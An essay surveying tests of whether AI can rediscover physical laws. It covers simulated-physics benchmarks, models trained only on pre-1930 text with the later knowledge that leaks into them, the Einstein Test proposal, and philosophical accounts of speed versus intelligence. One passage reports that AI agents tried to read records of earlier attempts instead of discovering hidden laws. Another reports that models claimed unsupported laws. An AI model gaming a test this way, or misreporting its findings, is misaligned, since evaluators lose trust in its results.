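A language model that states Newton's law may be remembering it. Researchers can address this by training a model only on texts from before a discovery, or by testing it in simulations with different laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as gravity that weakens faster with distance than Newton's or forces that reverse from time to time. The model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they move, then receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. After several rounds, it must explain the law in words and write a program that predicts new paths.

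| | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% |

These were the best two of eleven models. GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately but explained them slightly less well, and its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants.

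Even these two models failed in worlds where something important was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. The falling apple is a problem of this kind, because the camera doesn't show the Earth.

Wiemann and colleagues criticise earlier tests for revealing most of the problem's structure, for example by naming the variables or by changing only the constants in a familiar law. Their own test reveals less, with no list of permitted formulas and no indication of which features matter. It does tell the model that it is looking for a law, that the law may be strange, and that the data are positions and velocities of particles.

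In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models no task except to explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. For example, two balls might rise into the air when they came close together. The models could push and throw things, and build tools such as pendulums and weighing platforms. A discovery counted only if the report stated the law correctly and the model's own experiments supported everything in the report.

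OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did.

| Conditions for GPT-6 Astra | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| The same, with a task and a clue | 28.6% |
| Free exploration, up to 500 turns | 14.3% |
| Free exploration, no tool building | 4.8% |

Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19.0%, a difference of only one run in 42. But every report by Claude Opus 5 failed the check on evidence. The clue added five discoveries in 42 runs, so its effect may be real, but its size is uncertain.

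More time didn't help, because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns whatever the limit. Results depended more on which observations a model followed up. In one room, a force pushed a red ball north but paused whenever the model pushed or threw something. When GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again, it dropped its plan and investigated the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan.

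Some models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the room with ordinary physics, Yang and colleagues rejected 36% of the reports for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey tile had low friction from the fact that a ball rolled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push.

In all these rooms the simulator supplied positions and motions as numbers, so the models didn't have to interpret images. They also knew ordinary physics from their training, so unlike a mind that had never seen anything fall, they knew what to expect and could recognize what was odd.

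### An alien message for human readers

In June 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers of the website LessWrong a human version of the problem in Yudkowsky's story. They got one binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. They could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that generated it. The file had 134,080 bits, about a thirtieth of one grid in the story.

They solved it in two days. One reader recognised that each block of 64 bits was a number in the standard format that computers use for decimals. The first few were 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Others noticed that numbers often came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15, and that later numbers seemed to depend on much earlier ones. The reader who found the solution saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one and worked out the remaining rules from there:

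1. Start with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and take the first two numbers, a and b.
2. If either is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, write a/2 at the end of the list and move forward one place.
3. Otherwise write ab + 1, a − b and b − a at the end, and move forward two places.
4. Repeat with the next two numbers.

A short program based on these rules reproduced the file exactly. In Python it takes about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, far too many for blind search. The readers succeeded because they could work in stages and check each one. For example, if half of one 64-bit number keeps matching another exactly, the match is not a coincidence.

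The contestants received no list of variables or formulas, so this is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the Cornell pendulum. But they did know the number format, which disappointed one reader who had argued beforehand that an arbitrary file is hard to decode because its encoding is ambiguous. The contest's author later agreed that the puzzle had been too easy, partly because the file recorded every step of the process, whereas a scientist sees only a few measurements of a much larger system.

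A harder sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program about as short that ran for nearly ten minutes. Its author expected nobody to solve it, and nobody had posted a solution by May 2024, though some readers may have lost interest after the first contest. The longer running time raises the file's Kt score only about 20 bits above the first file's. The bigger obstacle is probably that solvers can no longer find simple relations between neighbouring pieces of the file, so they can't tell whether a partial answer is right.

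## Experiments with language models that know only old texts

General relativity is in thousands of books, so testing whether a machine can rederive it requires a language model that has never read them. Researchers have begun to build such models by training only on text from before a chosen year. Tests that use newly written puzzle files or invented worlds don't need this precaution, because no solver can have read the answers.

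### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Developers would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test*, an entry in an online news digest, describes a later version in which the knowledge stops before 1905 and the target is special relativity. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" do this.

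The cut-off year determines how much work is left for the model. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a prediction that gravity bends starlight. Minkowski had joined space and time into one four-dimensional geometry, and the mathematics of curvature was in print. A model trained on all of this would start with the equivalence principle, which Einstein called his happiest thought, but it would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, as he did in 1912, and then find the field equations.

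A different weakness of the 1905 version is that a model could repeat nearly all the equations of special relativity from memory. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published them by 1904, as part of a theory that kept the ether, the supposed medium for light. The grader would have to decide whether the model had also understood the equations as Einstein did.

Five academics published more detailed rules in 2026 under the name of the Einstein Test, which could use any major discovery:

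1. The developers submit their system's design and training method.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
3. The testers explain which problems puzzled scientists at the time.
4. The system can ask for experiments. Experts act as its research assistants and supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them.
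5. The test ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The research assistants would let the machine choose its observations, which a superintelligence watching a webcam can't do. But they might help too much with general relativity. The telescopes that measured the bending of starlight in 1919 already existed in 1911, so the assistants would presumably have to provide the result, 1.75 arcseconds. That is about twice what Einstein predicted in 1911, and it would have shown that his assumption of flat space, which misled him until November 1915, was wrong.

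The rule about wrong answers, however, is so strict that Einstein would have failed, because he defended the *Entwurf* theory for two years before abandoning it.

The designers leave limits on time and computing for later. Without those limits, passing the test wouldn't show whether the machine had picked good hypotheses or tried an enormous number of bad ones.

### Models with knowledge up to 1900, 1913 and 1930

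Michael Hla tried a small version of the test in his project Machina Mirabilis. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) count it as an attempt at Hassabis's proposal. Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it four physics problems. It had more to discover than Hassabis's model would, because its texts also predate special relativity.

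GPT-1900 is too weak for us to conclude much from its answers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave it and several similar models a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren in *A Language Model from 1913*. It got 23.9% of the harder questions right, where guessing would get about 25%. If such a model writes something sensible about gravity, it could easily be luck, and its mistakes wouldn't show that the texts of 1900 contained too little to go on.

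Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its cut-off is closer to the one Hassabis suggested, but they did not test it on relativity.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest of these models, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could rederive general relativity, because newspapers and popular books discussed the theory throughout the 1920s. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford mention Hassabis's question but suggest testing whether the model can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine.

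They did try Talkie on computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. Given a few short Python programs as examples, it sometimes wrote correct new ones. In the best case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Talkie seems to have applied the idea that decoding reverses encoding, but deriving general relativity would take a far longer chain of such steps.

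| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | about 36 trillion | 51.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, has less than a third of Talkie's parameters but learned from nearly 140 times as much text. Unfamiliar language accounts for some of its lead. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday activities, in old-fashioned prose, Qwen3-4B's lead over GPT-1900 shrank from 34 points to 18, as its score fell from 66% to 54% and GPT-1900's rose from 32% to 36%.

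For a closer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect much of the rest comes from the subjects old texts cover and from errors software makes in transcribing scanned pages. In their experiments, a model trained on software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

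Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026. But that September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper about using such models to study the human mind, still listed the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest. A model with a 1911 cut-off would have less text to train on than one with a 1930 cut-off.

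Physics is a small part of this text. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus, though some of its books are about science too. Much of what Einstein needed was not in English. He published his own papers in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote their 1901 article in French. TypewriterLM's corpus is entirely English, and Talkie's is mostly English. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 could therefore lack the papers that make 1911 a reasonable starting point.

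### Later knowledge in old libraries

Levine and colleagues found later knowledge in their own checks of Talkie, although they write that models like it are free of such knowledge "by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later knowledge can come from a modern book catalogued with the wrong date, or from a new introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues had filtered the texts for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

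Luo and colleagues measured such leakage by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. To pass under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the year.

| Model | Events before the cut-off, strict | Events after the cut-off, strict | Events after the cut-off, relaxed |
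|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

These rates are weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of what has leaked. Suppose GPT-1900's texts covered 1% of the 1,246 later events, and covered them as thoroughly as the earlier ones. If the model recalled 5.6% of those, it would answer about 0.7 questions correctly on average, and the test would probably miss the leak. Larger models remember more, so leakage is likely to matter more as these models improve.

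A test on historical events could also miss leaked physics. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serial publications. The catalogue dated each series by its first year, so volumes printed after 1913 passed the filter. Scientific journals could leak in the same way. *Nature* began in 1869, so a filter that used this date would let in its 1919 reports of the eclipse that made Einstein famous.

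One remedy is to check dates more carefully. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains models on Polish text from before 1918, audits each publication date instead of assuming it is correct. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. At least the earliest of these could be tested on general relativity, which dates from 1915, if its training data contains no later text.

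Later knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. At that point the model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. Hla's model learned to do this from answers written by modern language models. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers out of five and trained it to get higher ratings. After this, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in bulleted lists.

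Talkie probably learned little about physics from the marks, because they were for following instructions. The risk would be much greater if someone used this method to train a model to reason about gravity, because the judge would know general relativity. A mark out of five can carry up to 2.3 bits, so 100 marked answers could in principle pass on 230 bits, far more than the 80 that might be enough to specify the theory in a good vocabulary of ideas.

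Luo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by restricting TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from an old source text and a short list of common words. Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them. The drawback of this restriction is that old books contain few examples of someone working through a new physics problem.

Even a genuinely old book can contain something like the answer. In 1870 the English mathematician William Clifford told the Cambridge Philosophical Society that space might be curved on a small scale, and that the movement of matter might be a change in this curvature. He had no field equations and didn't connect the idea with the equal fall of all bodies. But if a model with a cut-off of 1900 produced the idea that matter is curved space, it might be reproducing Clifford's.

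### Hints and graders

Even if a model's texts are perfectly clean, the question it is asked can give away part of the answer. The designers of the Einstein Test warn against this, but one of their own examples has the problem. They suggest asking a machine with knowledge up to 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation by then, and it is a consequence of special relativity, the theory the machine is supposed to find.

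A hint can narrow down the possible answers as much as evidence can. A tester who picks the three most relevant facts out of a thousand that physicists knew in 1911 is choosing among about 166 million combinations. Giving a model the right three therefore provides about 27 bits of information, enough to single out one hypothesis among 100 million. Einstein had to make that choice himself when he decided that the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate mattered more than most of what he knew. A prompt that also supplied his assumptions would let the model skip the step that Zahavy thinks machines can't take.

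A grader who knows the answer may also be too generous. Suppose a model writes that gravity and acceleration are the same kind of thing. The grader may read this as Einstein's equivalence principle, but a Victorian textbook writer could say much the same and mean only that gravity makes things accelerate. The grader could tell the two meanings apart if the model went on to say that gravity must bend light or slow clocks.

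Graders can also mark correct answers as wrong. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics tests had counted as wrong and found only 12 real physics errors by the models. The other problems included badly worded questions, mistaken reference answers and graders who had rejected correct work. Those questions had checkable answers, and a vague sentence about gravity is harder to grade.

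Testers can limit generous grading by fixing the rules beforehand. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its procedure in advance, used two judges for each answer and had people audit the verdicts. A tester could also ask the model to predict a number. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a theoretical physicist, gives less weight to explaining a known result than to predicting a new one. Astronomers had published Mercury's discrepancy long before 1911, so a model could adjust its theory until it fitted. But no text from 1911 gives 1.75 arcseconds for starlight that grazes the Sun, so a grader would need little generosity to credit a model that calculated this figure from its own equations.

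### Using modern models instead

Modern models are much more capable than any of these, but *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling one to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

*AInstein* (2025), by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns famous discoveries into puzzles without the technical vocabulary and asks models to solve them. This prevents a model from looking up a name in its memory, but the model may still recognise the problem. *SciGame* (2026) compared real scientific relations with altered versions and found that models' existing knowledge helped with the real ones and hurt with the altered ones. A model's success with a disguised version of a real discovery therefore probably depends partly on memory.

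Keeping the answer out of the test materials doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) scores machine-generated research questions against what scientists later studied. It controls which documents a model can consult, but lists knowledge from the model's training as an unsolved threat. Even a test that uses an invented law isn't necessarily fair. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, found that AI agents working on hidden laws sometimes tried to read the records of earlier attempts, when these were visible, instead of rediscovering the laws.

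Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers test a model on a discovery made after its training. Researchers would then be able to use the strongest models, with all their modern training text. But each discovery can serve as a test only until newer models are trained on text about it, and discoveries as large as general relativity are rare.

Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, tested a narrower skill, doing the calculations that follow once somebody has written down a theory. They connected Claude to the algebra program Maple, gave it theories that modify Einstein's, and asked it to derive the equations for small ripples in an expanding universe. Given worked examples, Claude solved most of the problems.

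The worked examples mattered a great deal. Yanjiang (2026), in *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity*, reports that Claude solved three of nine problems when given only a written description of the method. The marking was lenient in places. One answer passed despite leaving out the equations for the smooth universe underneath the ripples, because the omission happened not to affect the result.

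Hell and Thiele's results support the idea that a machine could have saved Einstein months of calculation. But Claude didn't rediscover any of the theories, since it had been trained on modern physics and was given each one.

### What researchers think is missing

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new predictions or devices, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the last group and know of no AI discovery that belongs there. They don't think machines lack creativity, and they cite examples such as an OpenAI model that disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields.

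They think language models lack judgement about which ideas deserve the effort. They argue that new ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space, and that the hard part is estimating whether an idea will be useful and testable, and how much work it will take. This is hypothesis selection at the level of whole research programmes. They suggest that top physicists choose partly by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so language models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein worked on an unpopular idea for years.

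The paper slightly oversimplifies how Einstein worked. It says he started from abstract principles, found a theory that satisfied them and only then looked for evidence, but this leaves out his test of the earlier *Entwurf* theory on Mercury's orbit. A machine that followed the paper's version would lack one of the checks that helped him abandon that theory.

Shalyt and colleagues recommend historical tests like Hassabis's and expect to learn from failure as well as success. But failure by a model as weak as GPT-1900 would mostly reflect the shortage of old text.

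Some physicists are more impressed by what modern models have already done. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist, brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person. His former student Alex Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

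Strominger had picked a problem that experts could state clearly but had failed to solve. The result shows that a model can sometimes find an answer that experts could not, but it doesn't contradict Shalyt and colleagues, whose complaint is about choosing the question.

On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a more ambitious attempt, an 83-page paper on quantum gravity, the unfinished project of combining general relativity with quantum mechanics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra and used about 400 million tokens. The theory covers space without matter. Chandrasekaran claims that it gives finite answers where such calculations normally give infinities, and that it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies.

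OpenAI supplied the computing power, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the work. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Nobody can settle this argument by comparing the theory with a known answer, as a grader could in a test with a 1911 knowledge cutoff. Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity but, according to Science 2.0, no experimental evidence to choose between them.

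## Whether faster thinking counts as greater intelligence

OpenAI's internal model took 12 hours to prove its answer to the gluon problem. The same program would have written the same proof in 12 minutes on a computer sixty times as fast. It isn't obvious whether the extra speed would make the program more intelligent or only quicker. Yudkowsky's superintelligence raises the same question, because he gives human civilisation ten years to study each frame. That civilisation would have to run about 9.5 billion times faster than normal to fit ten years of thought between two frames of real video.

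The ending of *That Alien Message* depends on a difference in speed. The humans conclude that slow, rather dim aliens are running their universe as a simulation. They study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and build machines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast. Yudkowsky writes that they were "smarter than them, and thought faster", as if these were separate advantages. The aliens, who saw only three days of this, would have had trouble telling how much each advantage contributed.

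### Hutter's speed cases

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines an agent, such as a person or a program, that acts in an environment and gets information from it. He then changes the speed of the agent, the environment, or both.

If an agent and its environment both ran a thousand times faster, the agent would see the same things in the same order and make the same decisions. Someone could detect the change only by comparison with a clock outside. If the inhabitants of a simulated world could see ours while their simulation sped up, we would appear to slow down, but we would not seem less intelligent to them.

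Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. More information arrives between decisions, so the agent can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power to process it. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues who start answering immediately. He expects the benefit to be limited, since an agent can only search through so much information.

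If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations for each hour of its own thought. Hutter expects its decisions to improve in this case too. He suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, though he finds this much less clear. The superintelligence with the webcam is an extreme example. More thinking could help it invent general relativity but not choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's, because the frames contain almost no evidence on that question.

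Hutter then asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that responds identically to every input but more slowly. Some of his examples suggest that it isn't. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and two perfect players of tic-tac-toe can differ in speed but not in skill. But many programs make better decisions when they have more computing power, so extra speed can produce something that looks like intelligence. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

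Part of the difficulty is that the two programs behave identically only if the environment doesn't change while they compute. They would play the same moves in a chess game without a clock, but the slower one might lose on time in a five-minute game.

### Deadlines, efficiency and two kinds of superiority

One answer to Hutter's question is that only results within a deadline matter. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two early AI researchers, defined intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in an immense search space. The best argument for this view is that most problems have deadlines, as when a correct diagnosis must come before the patient dies to be of any use. The view is also easy to apply, because a tester needs only a clock and the answers.

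But the ranking can change with the deadline. Suppose one program solves 60% of a set of problems within a second and never solves any more, while another solves 20% within a second and 90% within an hour. On the deadline view, the first program is more intelligent at one second and the second is more intelligent at one hour, and the view gives no reason to prefer either deadline.

Another answer is to judge what a system achieves relative to the resources it uses. Yudkowsky starts from the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so he also considers the resources the system used.

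Yudkowsky's best argument compares evolution with human engineers. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, so a measure of intelligence that ignored resources would rate it very highly. But it took billions of years of trial and error, and Yudkowsky writes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would build far better things.

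Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by resources, but admitted that this was "handwaving". He compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports his view. At one guess per operation, a guesser would need about 1.1 trillion operations to get 40 bits, so the first mind need be no better than a guesser. To get 80 bits, a guesser would need about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

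Dividing by the resources used also favours trivial tasks. A program that finds the best of 1,024 options in 100 operations gets a tenth of a bit per operation, vastly more than any physicist gets. Yudkowsky therefore compares systems that have the same resources, and accepts that this may leave some pairs unranked. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed measuring how a system's output changes as each of its inputs changes. This suits Hutter's problem better than a single ratio, because it would show how extra time affects each system's output.

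A commenter on the essay objected that rare outcomes aren't always hard to reach. Only two sequences of ten million binary digits consist of a single repeated digit, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Many more sequences encode a pleasant song, so a song counts for fewer bits, but it is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit seems easy because people see the short program at once. Someone who could only guess and be told "yes" or "no" would find it harder than the song. That is a fair reply, but it means the count leaves out finding a good method, which is where most people would look for the intelligence.

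In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. By his definition, a person who learns a game in ten rounds is, other things being equal, more intelligent than a program that needs ten million.

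Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He mentions that one could also include efficiency in time, energy and computation, but leaves them out. His definition therefore limits observations, whereas Yudkowsky's trillion operations are a budget for computation. A superintelligence that needed only three frames but used a vast number of computers might score very well by Chollet's definition and very poorly by Yudkowsky's.

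The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed from quality in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds.

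The comparison with animals is the best argument for separating speed from intelligence. Few people think that a dog would discover general relativity if it thought a million times faster. But Bostrom also thinks that speed and quality of thinking can partly replace each other. In his view, each kind of superintelligence is better at some tasks, but each could build the others, so they could all eventually accomplish the same things.

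A person who never tired could carry out any computer program with pencil and paper, including one with superhuman abilities, but it could take a very long time. At one operation a second, reproducing one second of work by a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

### A blind enumerator that finds general relativity

Yampolskiy (2011) calls brute force the simplest kind of algorithm to discover and understand, and notes that it gives exact answers to hard problems where cleverer methods often give approximate ones. But it is extremely inefficient. Suppose a machine searches for general relativity this way, and the theory takes 80 bits to state in the machine's mathematical vocabulary, just under the 85-bit limit for a year's search. At 10¹⁸ candidates a second, the machine would check every 80-bit candidate in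 two weeks.

Someone also has to give the machine data that rule out shorter laws, including the speed of light, Mercury's orbit and many other measurements.

On the deadline view, the enumerator is more intelligent than Einstein, who took eight years. This looks wrong, because the enumerator succeeded only because the theory happened to be short enough. If the theory had needed 20 more bits, the search would have taken about 40,000 years. A supporter of deadlines could answer by setting many problems with solutions of different lengths, most of which the enumerator would fail. This is a good practical answer because it gets the ranking right without anyone looking inside the machine, provided the problems are varied enough.

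On the efficiency view, the enumerator should clearly score low, since it needed 2⁸⁰ guesses to gain 80 bits, exactly as blind guessing would. But the result depends heavily on what we count as an operation. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or between 2.5 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ over Einstein's eight years. The enumerator made 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses. If each guess counts as one operation, Einstein was about as efficient as blind search.

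The comparison favors the machine because it counts checking a whole theory as one operation, while for Einstein it counts every operation his brain used, including those for seeing, walking and sleeping. Counting the candidate theories each of them considered gives a more sensible result, because Einstein tried so few. The efficiency view therefore gives the expected result only if work is measured in a suitable unit.

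Chollet's definition has the opposite problem. With unlimited computing power, a program that tried every hypothesis in order of length would count as an excellent learner, because it uses information very efficiently. It needs no training and only enough data to check its answers. Some people would accept that result, since the program resembles Solomonoff induction, but the definition then can't distinguish good selection of hypotheses from fast search.

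The enumerator doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's scheme. No human works the way it does, so it isn't a faster human, and its results look like the work of a superior mind although its method is as crude as possible. We could say that it substitutes speed for quality, but the computation required doubles with every extra bit. Speed therefore soon stops being a practical substitute, which supports treating speed and quality as separate.

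### Block's lookup table

Brute force makes up for a lack of insight by using more time. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that uses memory instead. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the tester replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

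Block's machine would pass an hour-long test of conversation, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", meaning that it has no thought or reason at all. He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. A language model that repeats general relativity from a textbook is similarly passing on someone else's reasoning.

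Nobody could build the full table. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that a conversation contains 100 sentences an hour. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. A table for the apple would be much larger. If it listed the best theory for every possible set of three webcam frames, the number of entries would have about 6.7 million digits. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because the argument is about what the word "intelligence" means.

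The deadline view ranks the lookup table highest. Block also describes a version in which the conversations are arranged as a tree, so the machine only has to follow one branch at each turn. If the branches were well indexed, it could answer almost immediately. This is the clearest case against judging intelligence only by quick answers.

The efficiency view gives the same result if it counts only the work done during the test. To avoid this, it has to count the table's memory or the programmers' labour. But a physicist's brain also took a great deal of work to produce, including billions of years of evolution and twenty years of education. Anyone who counts the work that went into the table but not the work that went into the physicist needs a rule about where to start counting. Chollet's rule is to count built-in knowledge against the system. The table consists entirely of built-in knowledge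 and acquires no skills, so it has no intelligence by his definition. That seems right, and his view handles this case best of the three.

Bostrom's definitions concern what a system can do, so a lookup table with good enough entries would count as both a speed superintelligence and a quality superintelligence. Block would find this absurd, but someone worried about what machines might do could accept it, because such a table would still outwit its opponents.

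Block considers another way to exclude his machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding this to the definition, so that a system would be intelligent if it gave sensible answers without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it requires looking at how the machine works. He adds that if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a version of his machine with a smaller memory might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also only postpone it.

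The dilemma is serious if intelligence is all or nothing, as it is in Block's sense, but much less so when we are comparing degrees of intelligence, because then we can compare how fast the resources each system needs grow as the problems get longer.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees that we have to look inside the machine. He argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a tester might be able to detect that lack from the machine's answers alone.

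### A physicist with a million years

The last case is an ordinary physicist in 1907 who gets a million years to think about gravity. He doesn't age, forget or get bored, and he has all the measurements Einstein had.

The deadline view makes his intelligence depend on whether the million years pass for everyone or only for him. At normal speed, he misses every deadline that anyone cares about. If he runs 30 trillion times faster, he publishes after one second and looks like the greatest genius in history. His thoughts are the same in both cases, so it seems odd to say that only one of them shows great intelligence. A defender of the view could reply that an employer or an enemy would notice an enormous difference.

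On the efficiency view, the physicist's speed is irrelevant, and he is about 125,000 times less efficient than Einstein if he takes the whole million years. That seems a fair description of an ordinary physicist, but it understates his achievement, because most people would say that a mind that can reach general relativity at all has something a dog lacks. The ratio also can't show that a dog came closer to the theory than a simpler animal did, because it is zero for both if neither ever finds it.

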